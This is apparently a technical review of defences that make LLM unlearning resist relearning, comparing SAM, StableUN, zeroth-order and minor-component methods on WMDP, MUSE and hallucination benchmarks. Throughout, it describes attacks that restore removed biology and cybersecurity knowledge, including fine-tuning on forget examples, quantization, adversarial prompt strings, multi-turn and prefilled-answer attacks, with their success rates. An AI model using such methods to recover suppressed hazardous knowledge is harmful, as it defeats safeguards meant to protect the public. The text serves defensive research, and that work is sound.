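*Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* gives evidence against treating weight noise and gradient penalties as equivalent, as researchers long did. The usual argument for equivalence splits the Hessian into two parts. The first is built from products of first derivatives, and a gradient penalty also shrinks it. The second vanishes when the model fits all its training targets, but the paper finds that it matters in practice. An unlearned model is deliberately bad at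 predicting the forget text, so there is even less reason to ignore the second part in unlearning.

A curvature penalty compares the gradients at two nearby points:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \ell_f(\theta) + \gamma\, \|\nabla \ell_f(\theta + s v) - \nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2 + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta)$$

where $s$ is a small distance and $\gamma$ the strength of the penalty. The difference is approximately $s\,\mathbf{H}v$. Unlike SAM, the penalty does not charge for the slope itself. A straight ramp has no curvature and costs nothing however steep it is, although an attacker can climb it at a constant rate. Each step needs both gradients and then a derivative of the length of their difference, which makes this the most expensive of Fan and colleagues' alternatives.

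### Averaging checkpoints

Weight averaging changes neither the loss nor the gradient. It keeps a running mean of the weights at different moments in training,

$$\bar{\theta} \leftarrow \frac{n\,\bar{\theta} + \theta_t}{n + 1}$$

where $n$ is the number of checkpoints already in the mean, and the developer releases $\bar{\theta}$. This takes no extra gradients, only memory for one more copy. In ordinary training, the weights often bounce between the walls of a valley late in the run, and their mean lies closer to the middle, where the ground is flatter.

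During unlearning, the weights mostly move away from the original model. Their average is therefore closer to the original than the latest checkpoint is, and it may retain more of what the model was meant to forget. For this reason, Wu and colleagues average the current weights with recent checkpoints to test whether doing so moves the model back toward what it had memorized.

### Several perturbations at once: StableUN

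Wu and colleagues' algorithm, StableUN, can wrap around any of the common forget losses. It begins each iteration with a trial unlearning step, $\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla \ell_f(\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. It then perturbs the trial model in two ways, drawn at random from a pool of four. With $g'$ for the forget gradient at $\theta'$, the pool is:

| Perturbation | Perturbed weights |
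|---|---|
| Sharpness-aware, as in SAM | $\theta' + \rho\, g'/\lVert g' \rVert_2$ |
| Gradient-aligned | $\theta' + \mu\, g'$ |
| Gaussian noise | $\theta' + \rho\, u$ |
| Historical smoothing | Mean of the last five checkpoints |

The sharpness-aware and gradient-aligned perturbations point the same way and differ only in length, which is fixed for one and grows with the gradient for the other. The rest of the iteration goes like this:

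1. Compute the forget loss at each of the $T$ perturbed copies $\theta'_i$ and average: $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i \ell_f(\theta'_i)$. Wu and colleagues call this the forgetting feedback.
2. Compute the average retain loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ of the trial model on $M$ small batches of retain data or general text. This is the remembering feedback.
3. Form two gradients with respect to $\theta$, each containing half of the ordinary forget loss:

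$$g_f = \nabla_\theta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\ell_f + \lambda_f \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\right], \qquad g_r = \nabla_\theta\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\ell_f + \lambda_r \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\right]$$

4. If the two gradients conflict, meaning that $g_f^\top g_r < 0$, remove the conflicting part of $g_f$; otherwise leave $\tilde{g}_f = g_f$:

$$\tilde{g}_f = g_f - \frac{g_f^\top g_r}{\|g_r\|_2^2}\, g_r$$

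5. Update the original weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(g_r + \tilde{g}_f)$.

They set $T = 2$, $M = 5$ and $\lambda_f = \lambda_r = 0.5$. With one batch for each loss, an iteration needs at least eight gradients, whereas ordinary unlearning with a retain loss needs two and SAM needs three. The loss they print for gradient ascent has the wrong sign and would train the model to remember, but their description makes clear that they mean the opposite.

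The projection in step 4 gives retention priority. Suppose that a model has two weights and half the forget gradient is $(1, 0)$. Adding the forgetting feedback, $(1, 0)$, to this half gives $g_f = (2, 0)$, and adding the remembering feedback, $(-2, 1)$, to the same half gives $g_r = (-1, 1)$. The two conflict because their dot product is $-2$. The projection turns $g_f$ into $(1, 1)$, and the weights move against the sum of this and $g_r$, which is $(0, 2)$. This lowers the retain loss and leaves the forget loss unchanged to first order. Adding $g_f$ and $g_r$ without the projection would give $(1, 1)$, which lowers the forget loss but raises the retain loss.

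The retain side matters a great deal, because gradient ascent with forgetting feedback alone reduced MMLU accuracy to 25.5%, about the level of guessing.

The perturbations are surprisingly small. Wu and colleagues set both $\rho$ and $\mu$ to $10^{-7}$ and search for $\alpha$ between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-5}$. At the top of that range, the gradient-aligned perturbation undoes about 1% of the trial step, so the perturbed model has still forgotten more than the model at the start of the iteration. For Gaussian noise, the factor multiplying the trace is $5 \times 10^{-15}$. With perturbations this small, the forgetting feedback is nearly a second copy of the ordinary forget loss and increases the weight on forgetting by about half. The extra weight could make the model harder to restore even if the loss is no flatter. But it does not explain why, in their ablation, raising $\rho$ from $10^{-8}$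 to $10^{-7}$ cut the accuracy recovered by relearning from 8.2 points to 0.1.

### Changing the optimizer instead of the loss

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, keep the unlearning objective as it is and ask whether the optimizer affects how well forgetting lasts. They grade optimizers by how much information about the loss they use. Sophia, which uses estimates of curvature, has the highest grade. Adam, the standard choice for language models, uses running averages of the gradient and ranks below it. Compressed optimizers keep only a coarse version of Adam's or plain gradient descent's step. At the extreme, they keep one bit per weight:

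$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is the uncompressed step direction. Every weight then moves by the same amount, up or down. The version based on plain gradient descent is signSGD, and the one based on Adam is signAdam.

Zeroth-order optimizers have the lowest grade, because they compute no gradients at all. They move the weights a little way in a random direction and then the opposite way, and compare the two losses:

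$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{L(\theta + \sigma u_i) - L(\theta - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i$$

$L$ is the whole unlearning objective and $q$ is the number of directions tried. If the loss is higher on the plus side, the update moves the weights toward the minus side. The estimate is very noisy because a few random directions give little information about a slope in billions of dimensions.

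Lang and colleagues argue that compressing gradients makes forgetting last longer, even though it makes the optimizer worse, because rounding absorbs small disturbances. A slightly disturbed gradient usually has the same signs, so the training step stays the same. This argument seems weak because the rounding applies to the steps and not to the finished weights, which an attacker can still move by any amount.

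The argument for zeroth-order methods is stronger. With Gaussian directions, the average of $\hat{g}$ is exactly the gradient of $\mathbb{E}_u[L(\theta + \sigma u)]$, the loss that randomized smoothing minimizes. The optimizer therefore changes the effective objective, smoothing both the retain loss and the forget loss.

The smoothing comes from the finite distance $\sigma$, not from the randomness of the steps. Zhang and colleagues show this in their analysis of zeroth-order methods, using the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(y^\top z - 1)^2$, whose flattest minima have $y = z$. Gradient descent left the trace of the Hessian almost unchanged, and so did a zeroth-order method with $\sigma$ close to zero, even though its steps were random. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the trace fell. They prove that the imbalance $\|y\|^2 - \|z\|^2$ shrinks on average in proportion to $e^{-2\sigma^2 t}$, where $t$ is the number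 of steps times the learning rate. At $\sigma = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.01, halving the imbalance takes about 3,500 steps.

Lang and colleagues' general guarantee assumes a convex loss, which has no separate valleys, and needs a number of steps that grows with the fourth power of the number of weights. A language model's loss is not convex, and the model has too many weights for that many steps to be practical. To make unlearning more stable, they also draw random directions of length one instead of Gaussian vectors. At the same $\sigma$, this divides the trace penalty by roughly the number of weights, so smoothing may be a small part of what their optimizer does.

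They offer a second explanation, that zeroth-order training ends in a different region of the loss landscape. To test it, they mixed the weights of pairs of unlearned models in varying proportions. Scores on the Harry Potter books stayed stable along the whole path between the Adam model and the models trained with sign-based optimizers, but not between the Adam model and the zeroth-order one. This suggests that the Adam and zeroth-order solutions lie in separate basins, but it does not show that the zeroth-order basin is flatter.

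Zeroth-order unlearning removes less of the targeted text and damages the model more, so Lang and colleagues propose a hybrid. It alternates equal blocks of Adam and zeroth-order steps, 20 of each on the Harry Potter books, and always ends with a zeroth-order block. The table shows their results with NPO on those books, with verbatim recall after quantization in the last column. Quantization rounds the weights to four bits to save memory and can accidentally restore forgotten text.

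| | VerbMem | KnowMem | Retained knowledge | VerbMem after quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 | 85.3 |
| Adam | 0 | 0 | 53.7 | 48.5 |
| signSGD | 0 | 0 | 44.5 | 15.6 |
| signAdam | 0 | 0 | 35.9 | 30.7 |
| Randomized smoothing | 0 | 0 | 54.6 | 34.5 |
| SAM | 0 | 0 | 35.2 | 30.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 | 23.9 | 36.6 | 16.2 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 0 |

Quantization does not target the forgotten text, so it resembles random noise more than an attack. To test relearning, Lang and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models for 100 steps on part of the forget set. Afterwards, the zeroth-order models had lower verbatim and factual recall than those trained with Adam, the sign-based methods or randomized smoothing. This held on both the books and the news articles, with both gradient difference and NPO. On the books, randomized smoothing came second,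 and the sign-based methods beat Adam only occasionally, despite their good results under quantization. In a separate comparison on the books, the hybrid recovered much less than Adam, signAdam or SAM, and it still recovered less than Adam and SAM when the attacker used retain data.

On the WMDP biology questions, the relearning attack on Zephyr-7B used 40 forget examples over increasing numbers of epochs. The hybrid beat Adam, signAdam and SAM with both RMU and NPO. The pure zeroth-order models performed worst before the attack, but after enough epochs they resisted relearning better than even the hybrid. On TOFU, where the task was to forget 10% of the authors, the hybrid and the pure zeroth-order method both resisted relearning better than Adam.

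The runs in these comparisons differ in more than the optimizer. On WMDP, the zeroth-order and hybrid runs lasted 400 steps, with learning rates searched up to $5 \times 10^{-5}$, while the others lasted 150 steps, with rates searched up to $10^{-5}$. Longer runs with larger steps can move the weights further from the original model, which might slow relearning. General ability also fell in some cases. Before unlearning, the model averaged 53.3 on three tests of common sense, truthfulness and school science. After RMU on WMDP, it averaged 53.4 with Adam, 48.9 with the hybrid and 41.5 with the zeroth-order optimizer. After NPO, the order reversed, but all three scores were far below the original, at 33.1 with Adam, 35.9 with the hybrid and 41.1 with the zeroth-order optimizer.

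The hybrid at least adds little time. With NPO on the MUSE books, it took 21.9 minutes, compared with 18.9 for Adam and 35.9 for SAM. Across the four MUSE settings, SAM took 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as Adam, more than expected from its one extra forget gradient, while randomized smoothing stayed within about 8% of Adam's time.

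## How much do these methods slow relearning in their authors' tests?

In their authors' tests, smoothing methods nearly always slow relearning, and SAM almost stops it when the attack is very small. The main tests use models with about seven billion weights, and most attacks train on between 20 and a few hundred examples. The scores come from multiple-choice questions or from comparing the model's words with a reference, so a model that has stopped answering properly can score the same as one that has forgotten. None of these experiments holds out part of the facts the way Deeb and Roger do.

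### NPO with and without SAM

Fan and colleagues ran their main experiment on Zephyr-7B and the WMDP biology questions. They unlearned with plain NPO and with five smoothed versions of it, one using SAM and four using the alternatives they proposed. They then attacked each model by training it for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 forget examples, or for one, two or three epochs on 20 examples. They averaged the results over five trials. These attacks are light, with at most 60 weight updates each.

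SAM and the other smoothing methods consistently improved resistance to relearning. The table shows UE for plain NPO and for SAM, along with the share of the forgetting that remains after the attack.

| | Before attack | 20 examples | 60 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, UE | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| NPO with SAM, UE | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| NPO, share surviving | 100% | 55% | 3% |
| NPO with SAM, share surviving | 100% | 89% | 24% |

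The shares are easier to interpret than UE, because a model that has forgotten nothing still gets a UE well above zero. Wu and colleagues and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) both find that the original Zephyr-7B answers about 64.5% of the biology questions correctly, which is a UE of about 0.36. Unlearning therefore raised UE by 0.38, and the share that survives is

$$\frac{\mathrm{UE}_{\text{attacked}} - 0.36}{0.74 - 0.36}$$

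With 20 examples, this gives 89% (0.34/0.38) for SAM and 55% (0.21/0.38) for plain NPO. With 60 examples, it gives 24% (0.09/0.38) for SAM and 3% (0.01/0.38) for plain NPO. The baseline is slightly uncertain because Li and colleagues measured 65.5% in the first release of WMDP and 63.7% in the conference version. Using either figure changes the shares by only about three points, but plain NPO's share with 60 examples is then either 2% or 6%, depending on the figure.

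These numbers also give a rough estimate of how much more data an attacker needs when SAM is used. Plain NPO falls from 0.57 to 0.39 between 20 and 40 examples, so by linear interpolation it reaches 0.45 after about 33. With SAM, the model reaches 0.45 after 60. By the same method, plain NPO drops to 0.70 after about five examples, while with SAM this takes 20. SAM therefore multiplies the data needed by about four at the start of the attack and by a little under two later on. These factors are rough because relearning curves aren't straight lines, but the advantage does seem to shrink as the attack grows. Someone who already has the weights would also have little trouble finding 60 relevant passages instead of 33.

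NPO itself lowers MMLU accuracy, and adding SAM does not fix this. The original Zephyr-7B scores 58.5% on MMLU, and plain NPO left it well below that in Fan and colleagues' runs. *RA$^2$* (2026), which compares many unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B, includes a gentler version of NPO with an added retain term that keeps MMLU at 58.5%. But this version still averages 52.8% on WMDP, so it has hardly forgotten anything. RMU does much better in the same comparison, with 27.0% on WMDP and 56.4% on MMLU.

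### Other forget losses and other attack data

That makes RMU the more attractive base for a defence if you want to use the model afterwards. But when Fan and colleagues also added SAM to RMU and to gradient difference, RMU with SAM resisted relearning less well than NPO with SAM. They attribute this to RMU working on a few particular layers, which limits what smoothing can protect.

This explanation is plausible, but Wu and colleagues' results don't fit it very well. They also applied RMU at a few layers (5 to 7), and StableUN still cut the text recovered by relearning on the MUSE news articles by more than half. Part of the difference may be that they fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the model and trains small added matrices, so an attacker who uses it has less freedom than one who retrains every weight.

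SAM also helped when Fan and colleagues' attacker trained on data unrelated to biology, such as news articles, school mathematics or film reviews. Because the SAM step during unlearning uses only forget data, this is some evidence that the protection extends beyond the direction it trains against.

*Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a similar result on the WMDP cybersecurity questions. Mode connectivity is the finding that a path of low loss often joins two separately trained models in weight space. The method looks for such a path between unlearned models and averages several solutions. After fine-tuning on generic Wikipedia text, the averaged model retained much more of its forgetting than a model unlearned with ordinary NPO, whose forgetting deteriorated quickly. Unlike the running mean of checkpoints that Fan and colleagues tried, this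 average includes only solutions that have already forgotten the material.

The gains on MUSE are smaller. On the Harry Potter books, SAM with a radius of 0.01 raises the share of forgetting that survives the attack from 32% to 42% for verbatim text and from about 25% to 36% for facts, calculated as before. These figures are hard to compare with the biology results, partly because Fan and colleagues give the size of the MUSE attacks as 75 to 125 examples in one place and 200 to 600 in another.

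### StableUN on five forget losses

Wu and colleagues tested StableUN more widely, combining it with gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, RMU, and gradient ascent with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities on retain data close to their original values. For biology they used Zephyr-7B. The other three models had already had extra training on the relevant subject: Mistral-7B on cybersecurity data, Llama-2-7B on the BBC articles, and ICLM-7B on Harry Potter. Only the biology test therefore deals purely with knowledge from pretraining, which Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment suggests is harder to remove.

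The WMDP attacks used 20, 40 or 80 forget examples, and Wu and colleagues averaged results over five random draws. With 80 examples, models unlearned with plain NPO or with gradient ascent plus the KL penalty returned almost to the original model's accuracy. StableUN improved resistance by an average of 14.55 on biology and 10.07 on cybersecurity.

Both numbers are written with a percent sign but are almost certainly percentage points. The paper's detailed scores support this reading for another reported gain, 23.67% for verbatim recall on the Harry Potter books. Relearning raised VerbMem by an average of 41.2 points without StableUN and 17.5 points with it, which is a difference of 23.7 points and a relative reduction of 57%. If the biology figure is also in points, it is a large gain, since only about 39 points separate the original model from guessing.

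The next table gives their MUSE scores after relearning. Each cell has the plain method first and StableUN second, and lower is better.

| | News, VerbMem | News, KnowMem | Books, VerbMem | Books, KnowMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.4 → 16.2 | 48.2 → 25.2 | 48.6 → 22.7 | 35.8 → 18.3 |
| Gradient difference | 43.6 → 28.4 | 53.6 → 36.3 | 35.2 → 18.7 | 42.1 → 15.3 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | 58.5 → 30.4 | 62.7 → 49.5 | 52.6 → 27.6 | 51.8 → 31.5 |
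| NPO | 46.7 → 21.5 | 50.2 → 50.8 | 43.8 → 15.2 | 39.6 → 18.4 |
| RMU | 42.4 → 20.3 | 53.6 → 25.1 | 41.7 → 18.5 | 36.2 → 17.1 |

StableUN does better in 19 of the 20 comparisons, usually by a wide margin. The exception is factual recall on the news articles with NPO, where the score after the attack is 50.8 with StableUN and 50.2 without. Neither version had forgotten much before the attack, scoring 42.3 and 44.2 against the original model's 63.2. Relearning then raised the score by 8.5 points with StableUN and 6.0 without. On the same articles StableUN more than halved verbatim recall, so a model can permanently lose much of a text's wording and still recall its facts.

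Gradient ascent leaves models with a score of zero on retained knowledge for both datasets, and StableUN raises that only to 1.8 on the books. A developer would not release such a model, however well it resists relearning. Gradient ascent does not account for the average gains, though. Without it, the average gain in VerbMem on the books is still 23.1 points. With NPO and RMU, StableUN slightly raises retained knowledge, but it stays far below the original model's. On the news articles, for example, NPO with StableUN scores 32.5, compared with 55.0 for the original model.

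The most dramatic result in Wu and colleagues' paper is probably a sign of damage. In an ablation with gradient ascent, training on 40 examples restored 9.91 points of accuracy without StableUN and just 0.12 points with it. Yet the StableUN model scored 24.36% on the forget questions before the attack, and so did three others trained with perturbation radii up to a thousand times larger. Four separate training runs would hardly agree to two decimal places unless each model gave the same letter to nearly every question. Accuracy on such a model cannot rise until an attack changes which letter it prefers, so the test would miss knowledge on its way back. MMLU was 36.6% at the smallest of these radii and 25.2%, about the level of guessing, at the largest. (The paper attributes the same figures to cybersecurity in one table and to biology in another.)

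The ablation with NPO is more convincing. StableUN cut the recovered accuracy from 4.98 points to 1.23, while MMLU fell only from 46.8% to 45.4%. In a further ablation, StableUN combined with each of two base methods left MMLU above 55%, but relearning recovered 7.4 and 5.6 points. The models that recovered almost no accuracy were therefore the ones that had lost the most general ability. The further ablation also tested removing the projection step that settles conflicts between the two gradients. This lowered MMLU by 4.6 points in one case and 1.9 in the other, but its effects on relearning were small and went in opposite directions.

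It is less clear how much of the effect on MUSE comes from the perturbed losses. Wu and colleagues varied the weights of the forgetting and remembering feedback, using gradient difference on the news articles. Adding the rise under attack to the score before it gives the final recall:

| Weight of forgetting feedback | Weight of remembering feedback | VerbMem after attack | KnowMem after attack | Retained knowledge |
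|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 21.4 | 29.2 | 18.3 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 27.6 | 34.8 | 25.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 28.4 | 36.3 | 26.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 27.7 | 39.8 | 26.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 27.3 | 42.1 | 27.0 |

Without StableUN the two recall scores are 43.6 and 53.6. Factual recall rises steadily as the forgetting feedback weakens, as expected if that feedback provides the protection. Verbatim recall hardly changes between weights of 0.7 and 0.1, so either very little forgetting feedback is enough for verbatim text, or something else in the algorithm accounts for much of the gain. On WMDP the forgetting feedback seems to provide the protection, because remembering feedback alone gave no meaningful protection.

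### Hallucinations in models that see

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* applies SAM to models that describe pictures, which often mention objects that aren't there. An earlier method, EFUF, unlearns this error by training against captions with invented objects. The paper's method, SARE, uses the same data but computes the gradient for the invented objects at SAM's perturbed weights, with a radius of 0.05. It trains only the layers that connect the model's image and language parts.

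The main score, CHAIR, is the percentage of captions that mention at least one object that isn't in the image. The attacker fine-tunes on up to 140 examples of the data that causes hallucinations. A separate test fine-tunes with LoRA on about 10,000 samples from the model's original training data. This run is far longer than the others in these papers, but it isn't aimed at the unlearned behaviour.

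| | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After 140 examples | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, EFUF | 49.4 | 41.8 | 48.9 | 48.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B, SARE | 49.4 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 37.9 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, EFUF | 69.6 | 43.6 | 59.1 | 58.6 |
| mPLUG-Owl-7B, SARE | 69.6 | 37.3 | 45.8 | 47.2 |

On LLaVA, EFUF loses nearly all of its improvement after relearning on 140 examples, while SARE keeps 99% of its larger improvement. On mPLUG-Owl, EFUF keeps 40% and SARE keeps 74%, so the defence reduces relearning there but doesn't stop it. In the LoRA runs, SARE keeps 77% of its improvement on LLaVA and 69% on mPLUG-Owl. Human judges who checked 100 captions per model found a smaller gap between the methods. After relearning on 140 examples on LLaVA, they found hallucinations in 29% of EFUF's captions and 21% of SARE's, compared with 42% for the original model.

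Inventing objects differs from knowing about pathogens because there is no secret for an attacker to recover, and the correct behaviour is obvious, which is to describe what is in the picture. SARE can train the model to do this while training it not to hallucinate. An unlearned biology model has no comparable right answer to give. I therefore expect these results to transfer best to unwanted behaviours with a clear replacement.

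The results also depend heavily on the settings. In a sensitivity test on LLaVA, SARE's hallucination rate before any attack was 44.0% at a radius of 0.01, 29.1% at 0.05, 29.5% at 0.10 and 50.2% at 0.15. The last figure is about the same as with no unlearning, which the paper attributes to a perturbation that moves the weights too far. The paper does not measure sharpness, because that would take too much compute for models of this size, and instead uses resistance to relearning and to LoRA fine-tuning as a stand-in. The experiment can therefore show that SARE works, but not that it works by finding a flatter minimum.

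### Adversarial prompts

An attacker who can't change the weights can still search for a prompt that brings the knowledge back. The usual method is an automatic search for a string of odd-looking text that, when placed before a question, makes the model answer it. Fan and colleagues found that SAM helps against such strings, although it doesn't train against them. In one of their examples, the plain NPO model answers when given the adversarial prompt, while the SAM model replies "n n n n n".

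Wu and colleagues report the same side effect for StableUN, with an average gain of 14.4 points in UE on WMDP under this kind of attack. They attribute it to the smoother loss. This makes some sense because changing the prompt and changing the weights both change the activations, so a model that keeps its behaviour under one may well keep it under the other.

Another possible explanation is that the smoothed models are more thoroughly broken on these subjects. Wu and colleagues' sample answers from StableUN models consist mostly of commas, dashes and stray letters, with or without the adversarial prompt. They also compare each model's output probabilities with the original model's and count a larger difference as better unlearning, but a model that prints commas would also do very well on that measure. The scoring can also overstate what the attacker recovers. In one example, a plain NPO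 model answers an influenza question without the adversarial prompt by picking the right letter, followed by commas. With the prompt, it picks the same letter and adds a made-up explanation of the protein's name. Wu and colleagues present this second answer as a failure of unlearning because the letter is right.

*Beyond Superficial Unlearning* also uses a much milder prompt, which asks the model to list every object in the picture. On LLaVA, this raised the hallucination rate from 34.4% to 39.9% for SARE and from 41.8% to 50.5% for EFUF. On mPLUG-Owl, SARE's rate hardly changed, from 37.3% to 37.5%, while EFUF's rose from 43.6% to 50.0%. But SARE had no advantage on yes-or-no questions about which objects are present. On LLaVA, the prompt lowered SARE's score on these questions from 86.7 to 67.7 and EFUF's from 85.9 to 68.5.

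*SAUL* (2026), which also builds on SAM, cautions that a model robust to weight changes may still be vulnerable to prompts or other recovery attacks. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* treats robustness to weight changes and resistance to prompts as separate targets, and smooths the model's internal representations as well as its weights.

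## Do the gains survive longer attacks and tests by other groups?

The gains mostly do not survive for NPO with SAM, the version that Fan and colleagues studied most closely. When another group attacked it for much longer, nearly all the forgotten knowledge came back. SAM does help with some other forget losses under the same attack, occasionally a lot.

### The held-out test on a newer model

Xiao and colleagues, who propose a competing defence, tested SAM on Llama-3.1-8B with the held-out relearning test. They used 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions from a cleaned version of WMDP, and a set called Years, which asks for the dates of twentieth-century events. They fine-tuned on 80% of the facts, for 100 epochs on the WMDP sets and 30 on Years. They measured held-out accuracy as the average probability the model assigned to the right answer, so it also reflects partial recovery. They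 averaged this accuracy over windows of ten epochs (three for Years) and reported the highest average.

This attack is far larger than those in Fan and colleagues' main experiment, where the model saw at most 60 examples, counting repeats. Four fifths of the cybersecurity set is about 162 questions, so if each question is one example, the model sees roughly 16,000 over 100 epochs.

NPO did not survive the attack, with or without SAM. The original model scores 57.6 on the cybersecurity questions. Unlearning lowered this to 23.9 with plain NPO and 27.7 with SAM, and the attack raised the scores to 57.1 and 57.7. On Years, where the original model scores 68.4, the two models scored 63.4 and 62.9 after the attack. SAM did better on biology, with 61.9 after the attack against 66.7 for plain NPO, but 61.9 is still close to the original model's 64.0. The maximum attainable score on biology may be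 higher still, because a model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 69.0. Fine-tuning on the questions probably also makes a model better at answering in that format, and Xiao and colleagues, unlike Deeb and Roger, did not correct for this.

The stopping rule may have put SAM at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues stopped each unlearning run once the model's loss on Wikipedia text had risen by a set amount, which they chose separately for each method. On the cybersecurity set, the loss had risen by 58% with plain NPO but by only 10% with SAM. By this measure, the SAM model's unlearning was much gentler, and a longer run might have held up better. A longer run would also have reduced general ability further, and MMLU had already fallen from 65.1 to about 60 for both models.

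### The cases where SAM helps

Xiao and colleagues also added SAM to two techniques that Sondej and Yang introduced in 2025. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store many of their facts, to produce outputs on forget text that are orthogonal to the original ones. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes from each weight update the directions that many inputs share.

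The table shows accuracy on the held-out facts after the attack, first without SAM and then with it. Lower is better.

| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 57.0 → 57.7 | 69.0 → 62.4 | 64.0 → 63.7 |
| NPO | 57.1 → 57.7 | 66.7 → 61.9 | 63.4 → 62.9 |
| RMU | 54.6 → 53.5 | 49.8 → 49.0 | 64.3 → 65.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 50.5 → 49.2 | 47.6 → 33.0 | 37.4 → 36.6 |
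| MLP Breaking | 55.8 → 47.4 | 58.8 → 48.5 | 51.5 → 47.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 37.2 → 28.5 | 29.7 → 31.4 | 39.4 → 36.9 |

SAM lowers the score in 14 of the 18 comparisons, but the median improvement is only 1.2 points, which means little with test sets this small. A fifth of the cybersecurity set is about 41 questions and a fifth of the biology set about 29, so one answer switching completely from wrong to right moves the score by 2.4 points in cybersecurity or 3.4 in biology. The rows for gradient ascent and NPO also amount to roughly one test, because with SAM the two methods produced models that match within a point on every measure and dataset. This is what one would expect if NPO was behaving like gradient ascent.

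The clearest of the larger gains came from adding SAM to MLP Breaking with CIR on cybersecurity. The SAM model started higher than the model without SAM (26.2 against 20.2) but ended 8.7 points lower, at 28.5, with no loss on MMLU. That is also lower than the 31.6 for Xiao and colleagues' own method on the same base. Adding SAM to the same combination made the result slightly worse on biology, however. The biggest gain in the table, 14.6 points for RMU with CIR on biology, came with a drop in MMLU from 63.7 to 57.2, so the extra resistance may partly reflect greater damage to the model.

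The gains for plain MLP Breaking are harder to trust. Its SAM rows for cybersecurity and Years are identical in all five columns of the paper's results, including a Wikipedia loss of 1.215 times the original. Two models trained to forget different things are very unlikely to produce identical results, so one row is probably a copying error, but the table doesn't show which. On biology, MLP Breaking scored 10.3 points lower with SAM than without SAM after the attack, but it was already 8.1 points lower before the attack.

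### SAM against minor-component unlearning

Xiao and colleagues' own method, minor-component unlearning, builds on their finding that relearning quickly reverses changes along the main directions in which activations vary. They find those directions by running principal component analysis on the forget-set activations, then remove the mean and the top few components before computing the forget loss. When added to RMU or MLP Breaking, this step pushes the model to forget through changes along directions in which activations vary less, which relearning reverses more slowly.

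Their controls support the choice of directions. On cybersecurity, with MLP Breaking and CIR as the base, removing the top 32 directions left accuracy after the attack at 31.6. Removing 32 middle-ranking directions left it at 36.9, and removing 32 random ones left it at 37.6. Among models that had forgotten equally well, minor-component unlearning still lowered accuracy after the attack from 38.9 to 32.6. It also reduced the rise in accuracy under attack on two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

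They conclude that SAM offers "limited robustness improvements", that its effects are inconsistent and that it often reduces general ability, while their own method, minor-component unlearning, is more reliable. Their results support the claim that SAM is inconsistent better than the claim that its improvements are limited. Across twelve comparisons (RMU and MLP Breaking, each with and without CIR, on all three datasets), SAM lowered accuracy after the attack by 4.1 points on average and minor-component unlearning by 4.6. Without the two suspect cases, the averages are 3.7 and 4.9. Minor-component unlearning helped in all twelve comparisons and SAM in ten. For gradient ascent, NPO and plain RMU, "limited" is a fair description of SAM's improvements, though it overstates them on cybersecurity and Years. For the other bases, it understates some of them.

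### The same books, attacked for longer

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* includes NPO with SAM as a baseline on the Harry Potter part of MUSE. The attacker fine-tuned the model on forget data for 50, 75 or 100 steps. Lower is better for the two forget-set scores, and higher is better for retained knowledge.

| | Attack steps | NPO | NPO with retain loss | NPO with SAM |
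|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerbMem | 50 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | 75 | 10.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| | 100 | 20.6 | 17.6 | 15.6 |
| KnowMem | 50 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | 75 | 16.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| | 100 | 34.1 | 33.8 | 35.4 |
| Retained knowledge | 50 | 32.6 | 25.0 | 8.7 |
| | 75 | 52.9 | 49.3 | 29 |
| | 100 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 60.7 |

After 100 relearning steps, SAM keeps a small advantage in verbatim recall and none in recall of facts. In a second run, where the attacker had only 100 examples, the SAM model scored 17.4 on VerbMem and 33.6 on KnowMem after 100 steps, and NPO with a retain loss scored 17.5 and 32.3. An ordinary retain loss did about as well as SAM, and each unlearning step took 7.7 seconds, compared with 11.1 for SAM.

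The retained-knowledge rows help explain the low scores after 50 steps. Early in the attack, the models answer badly on everything, including the knowledge they were meant to retain, and the SAM model is the worst affected. By 100 steps, both the forgotten and the retained facts have returned. An evaluation that stopped at 50 steps and tested only the forget set would show nearly perfect resistance.

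The same paper also independently tests adversarial prompts, which SAM had helped against in Fan and colleagues' experiments. It ran three attacks on Llama-2-7B after unlearning on WMDP biology and had a language model judge how often the output was harmful. Conversations that build up to the request over several turns succeeded 24.1% of the time with SAM and 21.9% with plain NPO. Writing the first 15 tokens of the model's answer for it succeeded 32.5% of the time with SAM and 31.9% with NPO, and an automatic search for prompts succeeded 0.6% of the time with SAM and 0.0% with NPO. SAM did not improve on NPO against these attacks, but none of them uses the odd-looking strings that Fan and colleagues tried.

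### Smoothing methods on invented authors

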